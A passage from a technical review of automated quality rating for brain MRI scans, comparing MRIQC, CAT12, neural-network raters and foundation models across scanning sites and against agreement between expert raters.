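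For the ABIDE-trained forest, the best threshold ranged from 0.25 at one CATI site to 0.8 at another. With the default of 0.5, the rater would pass bad scans that scored between 0.25 and 0.5 at the first site, and reject good scans that scored between 0.5 and 0.8 at the second. The forest's overall AUC of 0.70 on the CATI test set doesn't show this. For the CATI-trained forest, the best thresholds ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, which is narrower but still too wide for one threshold to suit every site.

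Training on varied data also made the scores more alike across sites. The team measured this with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the scores would have to move, on average, to turn one site's distribution into another's. Across the five largest ABIDE sites, the average distance was 0.26 for the ABIDE-trained forest and 0.07 for the CATI-trained one. The 0.26 probably exaggerates the site effect. Because that forest was trained on ABIDE, it separated good and bad scans there almost perfectly, so sites with different shares of bad scans would have different score distributions.

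The individual thresholds are rough estimates too. The CATI test set has 343 bad scans across 60 sites, or fewer than six per site on average, and even the largest sites may have too few to estimate the best threshold precisely. Reguig and colleagues concluded that the model could rank scans but could not classify scans from a single scanner without a settled threshold. They examined thresholds only for the forests without the four steps, so it is unclear whether normalisation would have brought the thresholds closer together, which is one of its main purposes.

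Bhalerao and colleagues saw the same problem when they tested the ready-made MRIQC classifier at thresholds of 0.4, 0.5 (the default) and 0.6. At one of their two sites from the Whitehall study of British civil servants, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 cut the share of accepted scans from 96.4% to 61.4%, because more than a third of the scans scored between those values. Experts had accepted 96.9% of the scans at that site. At a group of 1.5-tesla General Electric scanners, the same change lowered acceptance only from 96% to 86.6%.

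The two groups also needed opposite threshold changes. Raising the threshold to 0.6 increased kappa with the experts from 0.52 to 0.72 at the Whitehall site, while lowering it to 0.4 increased kappa from 0.25 to 0.5 for the General Electric scanners. The experts had rejected only seven scans in the first group and nine in the second, so a few scans could change either result. Over all 2,438 scans, neither threshold improved on the default.

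### Measuring from a site's best scans

Dahnke and colleagues avoid some of these problems by normalising differently. Their CAT12 rating combines four measures and does not learn from expert labels. The measures are noise relative to tissue contrast, voxel size, the sharpness of the border between grey and white matter, and the number of false holes and bridges in the reconstructed white-matter surface. They set the scale for most of the measures using simulated brain images with known amounts of noise, unevenness and blur, but chose the scale for voxel size by hand.

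To rate a scan, the software raises each of the four grades to the fourth power, averages the results and takes the fourth root. This gives bad grades more weight than an ordinary average would. If three grades are 2 (good) and one is 4 (much worse), the rating is about 2.95, while the ordinary average is 2.5. The software also reports the rating in points, where 100 is best and each letter grade spans 10 points.

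A fixed cut-off on this scale treats protocols unequally. Obvious movement lowers a score by about 10 points. If motion-free scans score about 88 under one protocol and about 75 under another, a scan with obvious movement from the first scores about 78, which is higher than a motion-free scan from the second. To correct for this, the software takes the upper quartile of the ratings within each protocol, the score that only the best quarter of scans exceed, and measures how far each scan falls below it. A value near zero means that the scan is about as good as that protocol allows.

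The upper quartile is a more stable reference than the median in a batch with many bad scans because bad scans rank lowest. Once they make up half the batch, the median falls between the good and bad scans, but the upper quartile stays among the good scans until about three quarters are bad. In a hypothetical protocol, scans without movement average 85 points with a standard deviation of 1.6, and scans with strong movement average 75 with the same standard deviation. The table shows how far a scan with strong movement, rated 75, falls below each reference value.

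| Share of spoiled scans | Points below the median | Points below the upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 11.1 |
| 30% | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 70% | 0.9 | 8.5 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 2.5 |

With a cut-off of 7 points, the median version misses this scan once half the batch is bad, while the upper-quartile version still flags it when 70% of the batch is bad.

CAT12 also does not divide by the interquartile range. At site C in the earlier example, ruined scans first got through because that range widened. Skipping the division is safe only if a one-point difference in rating reflects the same difference in quality under every protocol. IXI, a London collection with few movement artifacts, provides some support for this, as the standard deviation of the rating was between 1.61 and 1.64 points at all three sites.

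The method still fails if nearly all the scans are bad, or if a fault affects every scan equally, because the reference then falls too. A single scan is its own upper quartile, so it always gets a perfect rating of zero. Mixing protocols without labels causes the opposite error to using medians. In an equal mixture of the 88-point and 75-point protocols, the upper quartile is about 88, so every motion-free scan from the second protocol appears 13 points worse than it should, and the software would flag it. The rating also depends on dividing the brain into tissues correctly, and it does not account for geometric distortion.

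### A good AUC that does not test the normalisation

Dahnke and colleagues tested the rating against expert labels on MR-ART, which has three scans each from 148 people, one lying still and two while moving on purpose. The AUC was 0.974 when CAT12 divided the brain into tissues and 0.969 when another program, SPM, did so. Accuracy was about 90%. These figures are averages over three ways of grouping the scans. One grouping left out the light-movement cases, and there the software misclassified four scans in a subsample of 167.

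These results are strong, but they can't show that the normalisation works. All the scans came from one site with one protocol, so normalising takes the difference between each rating and the same number. This doesn't change how the scans rank, and the AUC depends only on their ranking. The AUC of 0.97 measures how well the rating detects movement, not whether a cut-off would work at another hospital.

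The test was also easier than routine use. The participants were healthy adults who moved on instruction, which gives clearer differences in quality than the mixture of small movements and equipment faults in an ordinary collection. The team chose the cut-off on one half of the files and tested it on the other, but each person had three scans, so the halves probably shared people as well as the scanner. The right cut-off is uncertain, because the paper gives best values of 1.55 to 4.2 points, depending on the grouping, but elsewhere recommends about 5 points for any movement and 7 to 9 for strong movement.

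Bhalerao and colleagues' results suggest that a protocol-specific cut-off might help. They applied an older CAT12 rating to MR-ART with their fixed cut-off of C minus. This caught 63% of the bad scans and passed about 98% of the good ones, so the cut-off was probably too lenient for this protocol. Across their own 11 groups of scans, the same cut-off averaged only 60% balanced accuracy. Those groups would be a much better test of the normalised rating than MR-ART.

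Dahnke and colleagues applied the normalisation to several sites in ADHD200, a collection of scans of children and young adults. The standard deviation of the ratings was between 1.0 and 1.6 points at five of the seven sites, but 3.5 and 4.1 at the other two. After normalisation, the low-rated scans at every site stood out on a common scale. The team used this to illustrate how the method finds outliers, but did not measure its agreement with expert ratings on this dataset. They present the rating as a way to find scans that a person should look at, and still recommend a short visual check where possible.

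### Harmonising the images or the metrics

Researchers can also try to remove scanner differences from the images before computing metrics. *Superpixel-ComBat multi-site harmonization of unpaired T1W MRI data in Huntington's disease* adapts ComBat, the statistical correction discussed earlier, to whole images. After the correction, MRIQC's signal-to-noise ratios rose in every tissue and average CJV fell by 0.08. Contrast-to-noise ratio did not change overall, but it differed less between scanners.

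Improving a scan's quality metrics doesn't necessarily make a rater more accurate. If harmonisation lowers the CJV of a scan ruined by movement, the forest becomes more likely to accept it, although the anatomy is no clearer. Harmonisation is better judged by whether the rater agrees with experts more often afterwards.

A site classifier can't replace that test. *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score* examined images from CycleGAN, a neural network that translates one scanner's style into another's. Classifiers trained on the original scans identified the site of these images with a balanced accuracy of 0.13 to 0.59, depending only on the random starting point of their training.

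Correcting one metric at a time also has limits. Solanes, Gosling and colleagues (2023) report that methods such as ComBat cannot remove complex site effects, such as those involving interactions between brain regions. Their work concerns brain measurements, but the same could happen with quality metrics. Two metrics might rise together at one site and move in opposite directions at another, while each has the same median and range at both. Site-wise normalisation would not remove that difference, which could still affect a forest because it combines many metrics.

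Adding a few labelled local scans may help more than any of these corrections. When Bhalerao and colleagues applied their classifier to MR-ART without any local training data, it caught 75% of the bad scans but rejected more than six in ten of the good ones, giving a balanced accuracy of 55.9%. Adding six labelled MR-ART scans, four good and two bad, to the 1,955 in the training set raised balanced accuracy on the remaining scans to 88.5%. This gain is surprisingly large for so few examples, and a different six scans might have given a different result. It also comes from a single site where participants moved deliberately, and good and bad scans are easier to tell apart there than in most hospitals.

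## Do neural networks that read the image directly cope better?

A neural network that reads the image directly has no metrics to correct, and it can match or beat MRIQC at the sites that supplied its training scans. At unseen sites, the two kinds of rater are about equally unreliable, though they often make different mistakes.

### What a network avoids, and what it can pick up

MRIQC has to divide the brain into tissues before it can compute many of its metrics, and this step fails most often on the scans that a rater most needs to catch. *Automated MRI Quality Assessment of Brain T1-weighted MRI in Clinical Data Warehouses* (Loizillon, Bottani and colleagues, 2024) tested FAST, a standard program for this step, on scans from the archive of 39 Paris hospitals. FAST failed on 2 of 50 scans with good contrast, 12 of 50 with very poor contrast, and 7 of 16 with severe noise. The paper concludes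 that tools like MRIQC are unusable on such an archive, where about a quarter of the scans are unfit for any analysis. *An Unsupervised Approach for Artifact Severity Scoring in Multi-Contrast MR Images*, which presents another tool, reports that MRIQC failed to finish on many images with simulated artifacts.

A network skips this step, so it always returns a result, and it is fast. *BrainQCNet* takes about a minute per scan on a computer with a graphics processor. Many networks also don't need site labels or a batch of scans from the same site.

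But a network can also learn a scanner's texture as a shortcut, and ordinary training does nothing to discourage this. As described earlier, the site of an ABIDE image is easy to identify. The title of *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) implies that the scanner can be identified from a network's output even before the network has learned anything about brains.

### MRIQC and CNNQC at 17 sites

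The most direct comparison is the 2026 study by Kaur and colleagues, whose MRIQC results appeared earlier. They tested MRIQC and CNNQC, a small network that rates horizontal slices of the head, on the same left-out ABIDE sites, where 342 of the 1,098 scans were bad. An earlier comparison by another group found that a network and MRIQC performed about equally well, but its test scans came from some of the sites that had supplied training scans.

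| Result at the left-out sites | MRIQC | CNNQC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy above 0.55 | 16 of 17 sites | 11 of 17 |
| Sensitivity above 0.5 | 6 of 17 | 7 of 17 |
| Both of these | 6 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
| Balanced accuracy above 0.5 | 12 of 17 | 12 of 17 |
| Best balanced accuracy at any site | 0.76 | 0.69 |

MRIQC was more accurate than CNNQC at 13 sites, and their accuracy was within 0.1 of each other at the other four. CNNQC caught a larger share of the bad scans at 14 sites, including 12 of the 13 where MRIQC was more accurate. Their balanced accuracy differed by less than 0.1 at 11 sites. Of the other six, MRIQC was ahead at four and CNNQC at two. According to the team's 2024 abstract, those four sites had the fewest bad scans and those two had the most. The abstract reports an average balanced accuracy of 0.60 ± 0.12 for CNNQC and 0.54 ± 0.12 for MRIQC.

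Both raters did best at SDSU, where each had an accuracy of about 72%. MRIQC accepted 92% of the good scans and caught 59% of the bad ones, while CNNQC accepted 57% and caught 81%. These figures imply that about 61 of every 100 scans at SDSU were bad. Per 100 scans, MRIQC would catch 36 bad ones and wrongly reject 3 good ones, while CNNQC would catch 49 and wrongly reject 17.

The decision threshold alone could explain a difference like this. If CNNQC rejects scans more readily, raising its threshold would make it behave more like MRIQC. The AUC would help settle this, but the study reports only accuracy, sensitivity and balanced accuracy. The 2024 abstract suggests that MRIQC had fewer sites with low accuracy because it normalises its metrics. A simpler explanation is that MRIQC accepts most scans, and most scans at most sites are good.

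Networks can also accept too many bad scans. *BrainQCNet* reports that the original network on which CNNQC is based caught only 41% of the bad scans in an independent sample.

The choice of expert labels mattered as much as the choice of rater. On new scans from familiar sites, CNNQC had a balanced accuracy of 0.76 and MRIQC 0.82 when both used the MRIQC team's labels. With ABIDE's own labels, CNNQC scored 0.86 and MRIQC 0.75.

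### From 99% to 76%

Chinmay Bakhale and Anil Kumar Sao designed the network in *Attention-Gated Convolutional Networks for Scanner-Agnostic Quality Assessment* to cope with new scanners. Its early layers detect local patterns such as ripples and blurred edges. An attention layer then gives some of these patterns more weight than others, which is meant to suppress features peculiar to one scanner. The network classifies each of the middle 50 slices of a scan separately and rejects the scan if it classifies more than half of them as bad.

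One network that reads the image directly was trained on 100 scans from MR-ART, a single-site collection in which volunteers moved on purpose, using only scans with the best or worst of its three quality grades. It was 99.2% accurate on scans of other people from the same site, but 75.5% accurate on 200 scans from the 17 ABIDE sites.

The network's 75.5% accuracy on ABIDE should be compared with MRIQC's balanced accuracy of 61% on DS030, not its raw accuracy of 76%. Half of the 200 ABIDE scans were bad, so accuracy equals balanced accuracy there, and a program that accepts every scan would score 50%. In DS030, 28% of scans were bad, so the same program would have a raw accuracy of about 72%.

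This favours the network, but its test may also have been easier. The paper describes its ABIDE scans as either "motion-free" or "motion-corrupted", which suggests that few were borderline, whereas the expert had marked most of the good scans in DS030 as "doubtful".

The network's sensitivity on ABIDE was 84.6% and its overall accuracy was 75.5%, so it must have accepted only about 66% of the clean scans. If 100 of a hospital's 1,000 scans were bad, the network would catch about 85 of them but also reject about 300 good ones. In ABIDE as a whole, 31% of scans are bad. At that share, the network's accuracy would be about 72%, compared with 69% for accepting every scan.

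Bakhale and Sao also tested simpler versions of the network. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two because the test set was evenly split.

| Version tested on ABIDE | Accuracy | Bad scans caught | Good scans accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 75.5% | 84.6% | 66% |
| Without the classification layers | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Without attention | 79.5% | 69% | 90% |

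The version without attention was the most accurate at the new sites, although attention was meant to make the network robust. With 200 scans, a gap of four points could be chance, so the result doesn't show that attention does harm. The full network's main gain was in sensitivity, but it also rejected more good scans. Bakhale and Sao credit attention with retaining sensitivity at new sites, and describe the overall result as "strong generalization" and "high resilience to domain shift". But the network's error rate rose from 0.8% on MR-ART to 24.5% on ABIDE, and the paper doesn't break down the errors by site.

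Their own comparison with earlier work includes a rater by Naveetha and colleagues that did better at new sites with a hand-made feature. It summarises each slice as a histogram-based feature and classifies it with a network of just 209 adjustable parameters. It was also trained on MR-ART, and on ABIDE it reached 88% accuracy and 89% sensitivity. The two teams may have used different ABIDE scans, but the result does not support the idea that learned features work better than hand-made ones at new sites.

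### Why BrainQCNet did better

The best results for a network on outside data come from an earlier study, *BrainQCNet* (2024). It used only 60 ABIDE scans for training, 30 of the cleanest and 30 of the most damaged, and added rotated and distorted copies of their slices. The network compares parts of each new slice with 2,000 stored examples of good and bad slices. Like Bakhale and Sao's network, it rejects a scan if it rates more than half of the slices as bad.

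The developers then tested it on 2,141 scans from ABCD, a large American study of child development, where reviewers had marked each scan "pass", "questionable" or "fail". They also tested three ordinary networks trained on the same 60 scans, and ran MRIQC on 410 of the ABCD scans.

| Rater | "Pass" scans accepted | "Fail" scans rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainQCNet | 82.4% | 91.4% | 86.9% |
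| Ordinary network (VGG19) | 99.2% | 81.8% | 90.5% |
| Ordinary network (DenseNet161) | 99.9% | 70.7% | 85.3% |
| Ordinary network (ResNet152) | 99.9% | 67.2% | 83.6% |
| MRIQC (410 scans) | 90.4% | 76.1% | 83.3% |

BrainQCNet caught the most bad scans, but one of the ordinary networks had a higher balanced accuracy. MRIQC also did far better here than on DS030, where it caught 28% of the bad scans. Since every rater did well, much of BrainQCNet's good result must be due to the test and not to its design.

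One reason is that the table leaves out the 559 "questionable" scans, which BrainQCNet split almost evenly, rejecting 304 and accepting 255. Without them, the raters only had to separate clearly good scans from clearly bad ones, and the networks had been trained on such extremes. The patients were also similar in age, because ABCD follows children and the median age in ABIDE is under 15.

BrainQCNet did much worse when the artifacts were milder. On the 908 ABIDE scans left over after training, which included many with slight or local artifacts, it detected 47.9% of the scans with artifacts, against 41.6% for MRIQC. On ADHD-200, where only 39 of 750 scans were bad, it detected 61.5% of the bad scans and accepted 80.2% of the good ones, so it rejected about 24 bad scans and 141 good ones.

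It is also unclear what the network responds to. One of the developers examined the areas that most influenced its output in 100 slices and found a visible artifact there only 52.4% of the time. The developers think the network probably uses signal from the background. If so, it may fail where MRIQC's air metrics do, such as on skull-stripped scans.

### Training on simulated movement

Bad scans are scarce, and experts have to label each one, but software can create them from clean scans. It shifts and turns the head into several positions and computes the raw data a scanner would record in each. It then joins pieces of these data and converts the result into an image, with ripples and blur much like those in a scan of a person who moved. The amount of movement is known exactly, so no expert has to judge it.

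Simulation also weakens the scanner shortcut. If one clean scan yields 300 copies with different amounts of movement, the scanner's texture is the same in all of them, so it doesn't help predict the label.

Loizillon and colleagues trained networks on research scans with simulated movement, noise and poor contrast, then retrained the final layers on 3,660 labelled scans from the Paris archive. On 385 other scans from the archive, the balanced accuracy for detecting bad scans was 87.1%, compared with 84.8% for networks trained without the simulation stage. The human raters averaged 91.6% against their own consensus. The largest gain was for severe movement, where balanced accuracy rose from 73.8% to 82.5%. Because the test scans were a random sample of the same archive as the labelled scans, the study shows that simulation improves the accuracy achieved with local labels, but not whether it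 helps at a hospital that has none.

*Improving Quality Control of MRI Images Using Synthetic Motion Data* (Bricout, Cho and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller study that used far fewer labels. The researchers trained a network to estimate simulated movement, then used 115 labelled scans from seven other sites to teach it three grades of quality. Its balanced accuracy was 0.41, against 0.35 for a network trained on the labelled scans alone and 0.33 for guessing. Only nine of the 224 test scans were in the worst grade, and the researchers acknowledge that performance was low.

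The strongest evidence that simulation helps on new scanners comes from a network trained without any real movement labels. In *Estimating Head Motion in Structural MRI Using a Deep Neural Network*, Bricout, Ebrahimi Kahou and Bouix (2025) simulated movement in about 450 clean scans to make about 138,000 damaged ones. The clean scans all came from two sites of a study of children and young people. On MR-ART, the network's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the experts' grades (1 is perfect agreement on the order, and 0 is none).

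That result depended on also varying the noise, blur and contrast of the images at random during training, so that the network could not rely on how one scanner's images usually look. The version trained without these variations fitted the simulated test scans best, but its rank correlation on MR-ART was only 0.11, so good results on simulated scans are a poor guide to results on real ones.

The team also checked the network on 15 sets of real scans, most of which had no quality labels. In 12 of them, people with higher estimated movement had a significantly thinner cortex, as expected if the estimates were right. This evidence is indirect, because other faults can also make the cortex look thinner. One of the two sets from General Electric scanners showed the link, but the other, with only 49 scans, did not. The study did not turn the estimates into accept or reject decisions, so it offers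 no threshold a new site could use. Training on movement alone also gives a network no examples of other faults, such as a wrapped nose or distortion from metal.

### Recomputing a network's internal averages

Many networks contain a step very like site-wise normalisation. It is called batch normalisation, and *Test-time Batch Statistics Calibration for Covariate Shift* (2021) gives the formula. For each internal feature, the network computes

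x̂ = (x − μ) / σ

where μ is the feature's average and σ its spread, and then rescales the result with two learned numbers. In ordinary use, μ and σ are fixed values from the training images. If a new scanner shifts a feature, the fixed values no longer fit, just as a median from site A does not fit site B.

One remedy is to recompute μ and σ from the new site's images. This needs no labels and no retraining. With few images the new values are unreliable, so *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) proposes mixing them with the training values. For n new images, the average becomes

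μ = (N × μ(training) + n × μ(new)) / (N + n)

where N sets how much the training values count. The paper suggests an N between 8 and 128 when there are fewer than 32 new images. With N = 16 and four new scans, the training average keeps 80% of the weight, so the correction removes only a fifth of a shift in the average.

The method also shares the main weakness of site-wise normalisation. At a site with many bad scans, the recomputed values make those scans look ordinary. This may affect batch normalisation more, because a few extreme scans change an average and a standard deviation more than the median and interquartile range that MRIQC uses.

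Batches that mix images from different sources are a problem for prediction-time batch normalisation, as they are for whole-batch normalisation of metrics. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020) assumes that batches are drawn at random from one new source.

Normalising each image by its own values avoids the need for a batch. In tests on breast MRI, *Single Image Test-Time Adaptation via Multi-View Co-Training* (2025) found this more stable than recomputing batch averages, and noted that hospitals often can't supply the large batches needed for recomputing them. But the network in that study outlines tumours, whereas a quality rater may need the image's own average and spread as evidence of quality. If noise makes a feature vary more across the whole image, dividing by that image's spread removes the sign of the noise.

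Other methods adjust the network to each image by checking its output. In *Test-Time Adaptable Neural Networks for Robust Medical Image Segmentation* (2020), a small module at the front of the network adapts to each scan until the outlined organ has a plausible shape. This improved results at new sites for the brain, prostate and heart. A quality rater outputs only a verdict, such as "reject", so there is no shape to check. Adapting the image until it looks normal could also hide the fault. Nobody appears to have tested any of these methods on a quality rater for brain MRI.

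### Foundation models

A foundation model is a large network trained on a huge collection of mostly unlabelled images and then adapted to many tasks. There is some reason to expect such models to work well at new sites and scanners. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (2026) reports on a 2025 competition that provided 60,529 unlabelled brain scans for training. The best models outperformed specialist models on data from clinics, even though the specialist models had been trained on the same kind of data as the test. Larger models and longer training brought little benefit.

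Neural networks that read the image directly may be less suited to quality rating than to other tasks. Developers usually want a model whose output stays the same when the scanner or its settings change. *BrainDINO* (2026), trained on about 6.6 million slices from 20 datasets, has this property. Its developers list tumour outlining and disease classification among its uses, but not quality rating. A model that produces nearly the same output for a clean scan and a noisy copy is useful for finding a tumour, but it has lost the information a quality rater needs.

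A comparison of ten pretrained models supports this concern. In *LoFi RADIO*, Martin, Kurmi and Sappo (2026) kept each model unchanged and trained a small classifier on its output to grade seven kinds of artifact in 531 scans of newborns from portable scanners with very weak magnets. BrainIAC, a brain MRI model, scored lowest, at 0.763. A model trained on ordinary photographs scored 0.825, and one trained on microscope slides scored 0.829. The researchers attribute BrainIAC's low score to its training method, which teaches a network to ignore changes in brightness and appearance.

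Martin and colleagues raised the score to 0.837 by combining three of the models into one smaller network, and their entry came third of 16 in a competition. The scores average several measures and give the most weight to the most common grade, "no artifact", so they look high partly because most scans lack any given fault. The team kept each baby's scans together when dividing the data but did not hold out any of the three sites, so the results can't show how the models would do at a new site.

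A rater that combines images with metrics has done better on outside data than raters that use either alone. In *MMRQA*, Jia, Gan and colleagues (2025) computed 15 quality metrics for each scan, rewrote them as questions and answers, and used these with the images to train a language model that also takes images as input. The model sorted scans into good, medium and bad.

| Rater | Accuracy on MR-ART | Accuracy on MyConnectome |
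|---|---|---|
| MMRQA | 88.1% | 72.2% |
| Best of the image networks on each dataset | 80.4% | 56.3% |
| Network of the same design as CNNQC | 79.1% | 52.6% |
| MRIQC | 71.2% | 46.3% |

Every rater lost accuracy on MyConnectome, a dataset that was new to MMRQA. The network with CNNQC's design lost 26.5 points and MRIQC lost 24.9, so reading the image directly did not reduce the loss. MMRQA lost 15.9 points. But MyConnectome contains 104 sessions with one person, so it shows little about how a rater copes with new patients, and the paper does not explain who graded its scans. When Jia and colleagues removed the metrics from MMRQA, its accuracy on MR-ART fell from 88.1% to 82.3%. They did not repeat that test on MyConnectome, so the paper does not show whether the metrics also help on scans from a new source.

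## How closely do the tools match expert ratings, and the experts one another?

Every score in the earlier sections compares a tool with human labels, and people often disagree about whether a scan is good enough. This disagreement limits how high any tool can score. It also means that part of the drop in a tool's score at a new site can come from different experts rather than a different scanner.

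### How far experts agree

Esteban and colleagues had their two experts rate the same 100 ABIDE scans. With the three original labels ("exclude", "doubtful" and "accept"), Cohen's kappa between the experts was 0.39. It rose to 0.51 when the team counted "doubtful" as "accept", because disagreements between those two labels no longer mattered.

Other groups have found similar figures. Reguig and colleagues cite a study in which five trained raters graded 80 scans. Agreement between raters averaged 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1 (range 0.38 to 0.72). In *A Standardized Protocol for Efficient and Reliable Quality Control of Brain Registration*, nine experts judged whether software had aligned 100 brains correctly with a standard template. Their average kappa was 0.54 (range 0.40 to 0.68). They agreed best on the clear failures. The overlap between two experts' sets of failed images averaged 0.8,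 where 1 means identical sets.

Esteban, Blair and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourced MRI quality metrics and expert quality annotations*, list reasons why one person's ratings vary, including fatigue, changes in viewing conditions and clerical errors. The main difficulty across raters is calibration, or getting everyone to apply the same standard.

Raters can use a scale differently even after careful training. Provins and colleagues gave four raters a written protocol and a three-hour training session. The raters then scored 20 practice scans independently and discussed their differences. For the study, they all used the same screen under the same lighting. One of the four still rated nearly every scan between acceptable and excellent, while the other three used much more of the scale. The intraclass correlation among the four, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that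 comes from the scans and not from the raters, was 0.54.

Each rater also saw 40 of the scans a second time without knowing it, and agreed well with their own earlier ratings. Much of the disagreement between raters therefore came from different standards, which each rater applied fairly consistently. A classifier can learn one rater's standard and then appear to fail when another rater grades the test scans.

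### The best score a tool can be shown to reach

Suppose that every scan has a true label, that two equally good experts sometimes get it wrong, and that their mistakes are independent. If each expert also rejects the right share of scans overall, the kappas multiply:

κ(expert 1, expert 2) = κ(expert 1, truth) × κ(expert 2, truth)

The kappa between the experts is 0.51, so each expert's kappa with the true labels is √0.51, or about 0.71. A flawless tool always gives the true label, so its kappa with either expert would also be about 0.71, not 1.

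The table converts this into more familiar scores, assuming that 31% of scans are bad, as in ABIDE under the 2017 labels.

| Who or what takes the test | Reference labels | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other expert | One expert | 66% | 85% | 76% |
| A flawless tool | One expert | 80% | 91% | 86% |
| A flawless tool | Majority of three experts | 95% | 96% | 95% |

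Judged against a single expert's ratings, a perfect tool would appear to miss a fifth of the bad scans. Using the majority vote of three experts instead removes most of this error. MRIQC reached 61% balanced accuracy on DS030, well below the 76% of a second expert, so disagreement between experts alone can't explain that result.

The model is simple, and real scores can be higher or lower than it predicts. If the same person labels the training and test scans, a classifier can learn that person's habits and score above 86%. If both experts tend to overlook the same faults, they will agree more often than their accuracy justifies, and a tool that detects those faults would have its correct ratings counted as errors. Esteban and colleagues note that human raters miss some artifacts entirely.

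Kappa also falls when bad scans are rare, even if raters are just as accurate. In the model, each expert catches 80% of the truly bad scans and accepts 91% of the good ones. If those rates stayed the same in a collection where only 7% of scans are bad, the kappa between the two experts would drop from 0.51 to about 0.28. A tool's kappa in a clean collection therefore can't be compared directly with the experts' kappa in a collection with many bad scans.

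### Labelling rules can change while the scans stay the same

Before training a two-way classifier, researchers have to decide what to do with "doubtful" scans. The 2017 team counted them as good, and the labels they collected show that this choice matters a lot.

| How "doubtful" counts | Bad scans in ABIDE | Bad scans in DS030 |
|---|---|---|
| As good (the 2017 rule) | 31% | 28% |
| As bad | 63% | 83% |

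MRIQC accepted 234 DS030 scans in the final test. The expert had labelled only 45 scans in the whole collection "accept", so under the stricter rule, which counts only those scans as good, at least 189 of the 234 would count as bad.

The labels for ABIDE have also changed between publications. The 2017 paper reports 337 scans labelled "exclude", 352 "doubtful" and 412 "accept", while the labels that Reguig and colleagues used have 158, 17 and 928. The third expert's review of the doubtful scans explains why most of them became acceptable. It doesn't explain the drop in "exclude", because reviewing only the doubtful scans could add exclusions but not remove any. At least 179 scans must have moved from "exclude" to another label for some other reason, such as a new round of rating or a different rule for combining the experts' labels.

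The gap between the two label sets is as large as many of the losses that researchers report at new sites. Even if all 158 later exclusions were among the original 337, the kappa between the two sets would be only about 0.55. A rater that reproduced the later labels perfectly would catch at most 158 of the 337 scans labeled bad in the 2017 set, a sensitivity of 0.47. MRIQC had about the same sensitivity, 0.48, at left-out ABIDE sites, where the label set did not change.

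Changing the labels seems to affect a rater's ranking of scans less than its decisions at a fixed threshold, because a new labelling rule mostly shifts the cutoff between good and bad scans. MRIQC had an AUC of 0.71 on DS030 when Esteban and colleagues trained it on the 2017 ABIDE labels, and the same AUC when Reguig and colleagues trained a later version on the newer ones.

Experts' labels also depend on what they are shown. The MRIQC experts saw each scan with cortex borders drawn by FreeSurfer, a program that reconstructs the brain's surface. Esteban and colleagues reasoned that bad scans usually produce faulty borders. They kept FreeSurfer out of MRIQC itself, partly to avoid testing MRIQC against labels that depended on one of its own components.

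This procedure tends to define quality as whether a scan is good enough to measure the cortex. Under the written grades in the 2019 paper by Esteban, Blair and colleagues, a "poor" scan may still serve as a reference for aligning other images, but it will probably give biased measurements of cortical thickness. A doctor looking for a large tumour could reasonably accept the same scan.

### Does removing the face change the rating?

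Provins and colleagues tested whether removing the face from a scan changes its quality ratings, using 185 scans from one 3-tesla scanner in the IXI collection. Each rater scored every scan with and without the face, in shuffled order, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The team preregistered its hypothesis that scans would look better without the face.

The hypothesis has a physical basis. Eye movement creates ghosts in the image, both in the air in front of the face and in the brain. The ghosts are easy to see against the dark air but hard to see against brain tissue. Face removal deletes the ghosts in the air and leaves the harmful ones in the brain.

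All four raters gave higher scores to the scans without faces, and the overall effect was statistically significant. The average increase was small, about 0.05 points across the four raters and 0.12 points for the most experienced one. Scores for the low-quality scans changed most, and some rose by a point or more, enough to turn "poor" into "acceptable".

Chance alone would produce some of that rise among the low-rated scans, because a scan that gets an unusually low score on one viewing tends to get a higher one on the next, whether or not the face has been removed. But chance can't explain the average rise over all the scans. The collection contained few very bad scans, and the best ones had no room to rise, so the effect could be larger in a hospital where patients move more during scans.

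Removing the face hardly changed MRIQC's metrics. Of the 58 examined, the only clear exception was the entropy-focus criterion, which uses all the air around the head. Experts' ratings did change, so a classifier that uses these metrics and was trained on labels from intact scans may seem slightly too strict to experts who rate scans without faces. Provins and colleagues recommend rating scans before removing the face, and sharing the quality reports made from the original images where these don't reveal who the person is.

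### Two tools and 2,438 scans of older people

Bhalerao and colleagues ran the largest comparison of ready-made tools with expert ratings on images of older people. They combined four collections, each labelled in its own way.

| Collection | Scans | Who gave the labels | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford memory clinic | 160 | One of four raters per scan, with a consensus on unclear cases | 10% |
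| Oxford Parkinson's study | 383 | One rater | 15% |
| Whitehall study | 775 | Two analysts, who settled disagreements by discussion | 7% |
| ADNI, an American study of Alzheimer's disease | 1,120 | Trained analysts at one laboratory | 4% |

The ADNI analysts graded scans from 1 to 4 and considered only grade 4 a failure. After reading the grade descriptions, Bhalerao and colleagues also counted grade 3 as a failure. The Parkinson's study had no ratings, so one person rated all 383 scans. That person rejected 59 of them, about a third of the 173 rejections in the whole dataset. The high share of rejections in that study could mean that people with Parkinson's disease moved more or that this rater was stricter, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

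Against these labels, MRIQC's ready-made classifier had a kappa of 0.30 and CAT12 had 0.28, but the two tools behaved quite differently. MRIQC accepted 91.8% of scans, close to the experts' 92.9%, but the experts had accepted most of the scans it rejected. Its kappa and the acceptance rates imply that it caught about 66 of the 173 bad scans and rejected about 134 good ones. CAT12 accepted 97.3% of scans and, by the same calculation, caught only about 37 bad ones but rejected only about 29 good ones. The two tools agreed with each other even less than with the experts, at a kappa of 0.23.

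The kappa of 0.30 is lower than the 0.51 between the MRIQC experts, but only 7% of these scans were bad, and kappa tends to fall when bad scans are rare. Two experts with the error rates in the earlier model would reach about 0.28 here. That doesn't show the tools were as good as a second expert, since real experts may make fewer mistakes in a clean collection. A fairer comparison would have a second person rate the same scans. The counts are more useful than the kappa, and a tool that misses about 107 of 173 bad scans can't replace visual checks.

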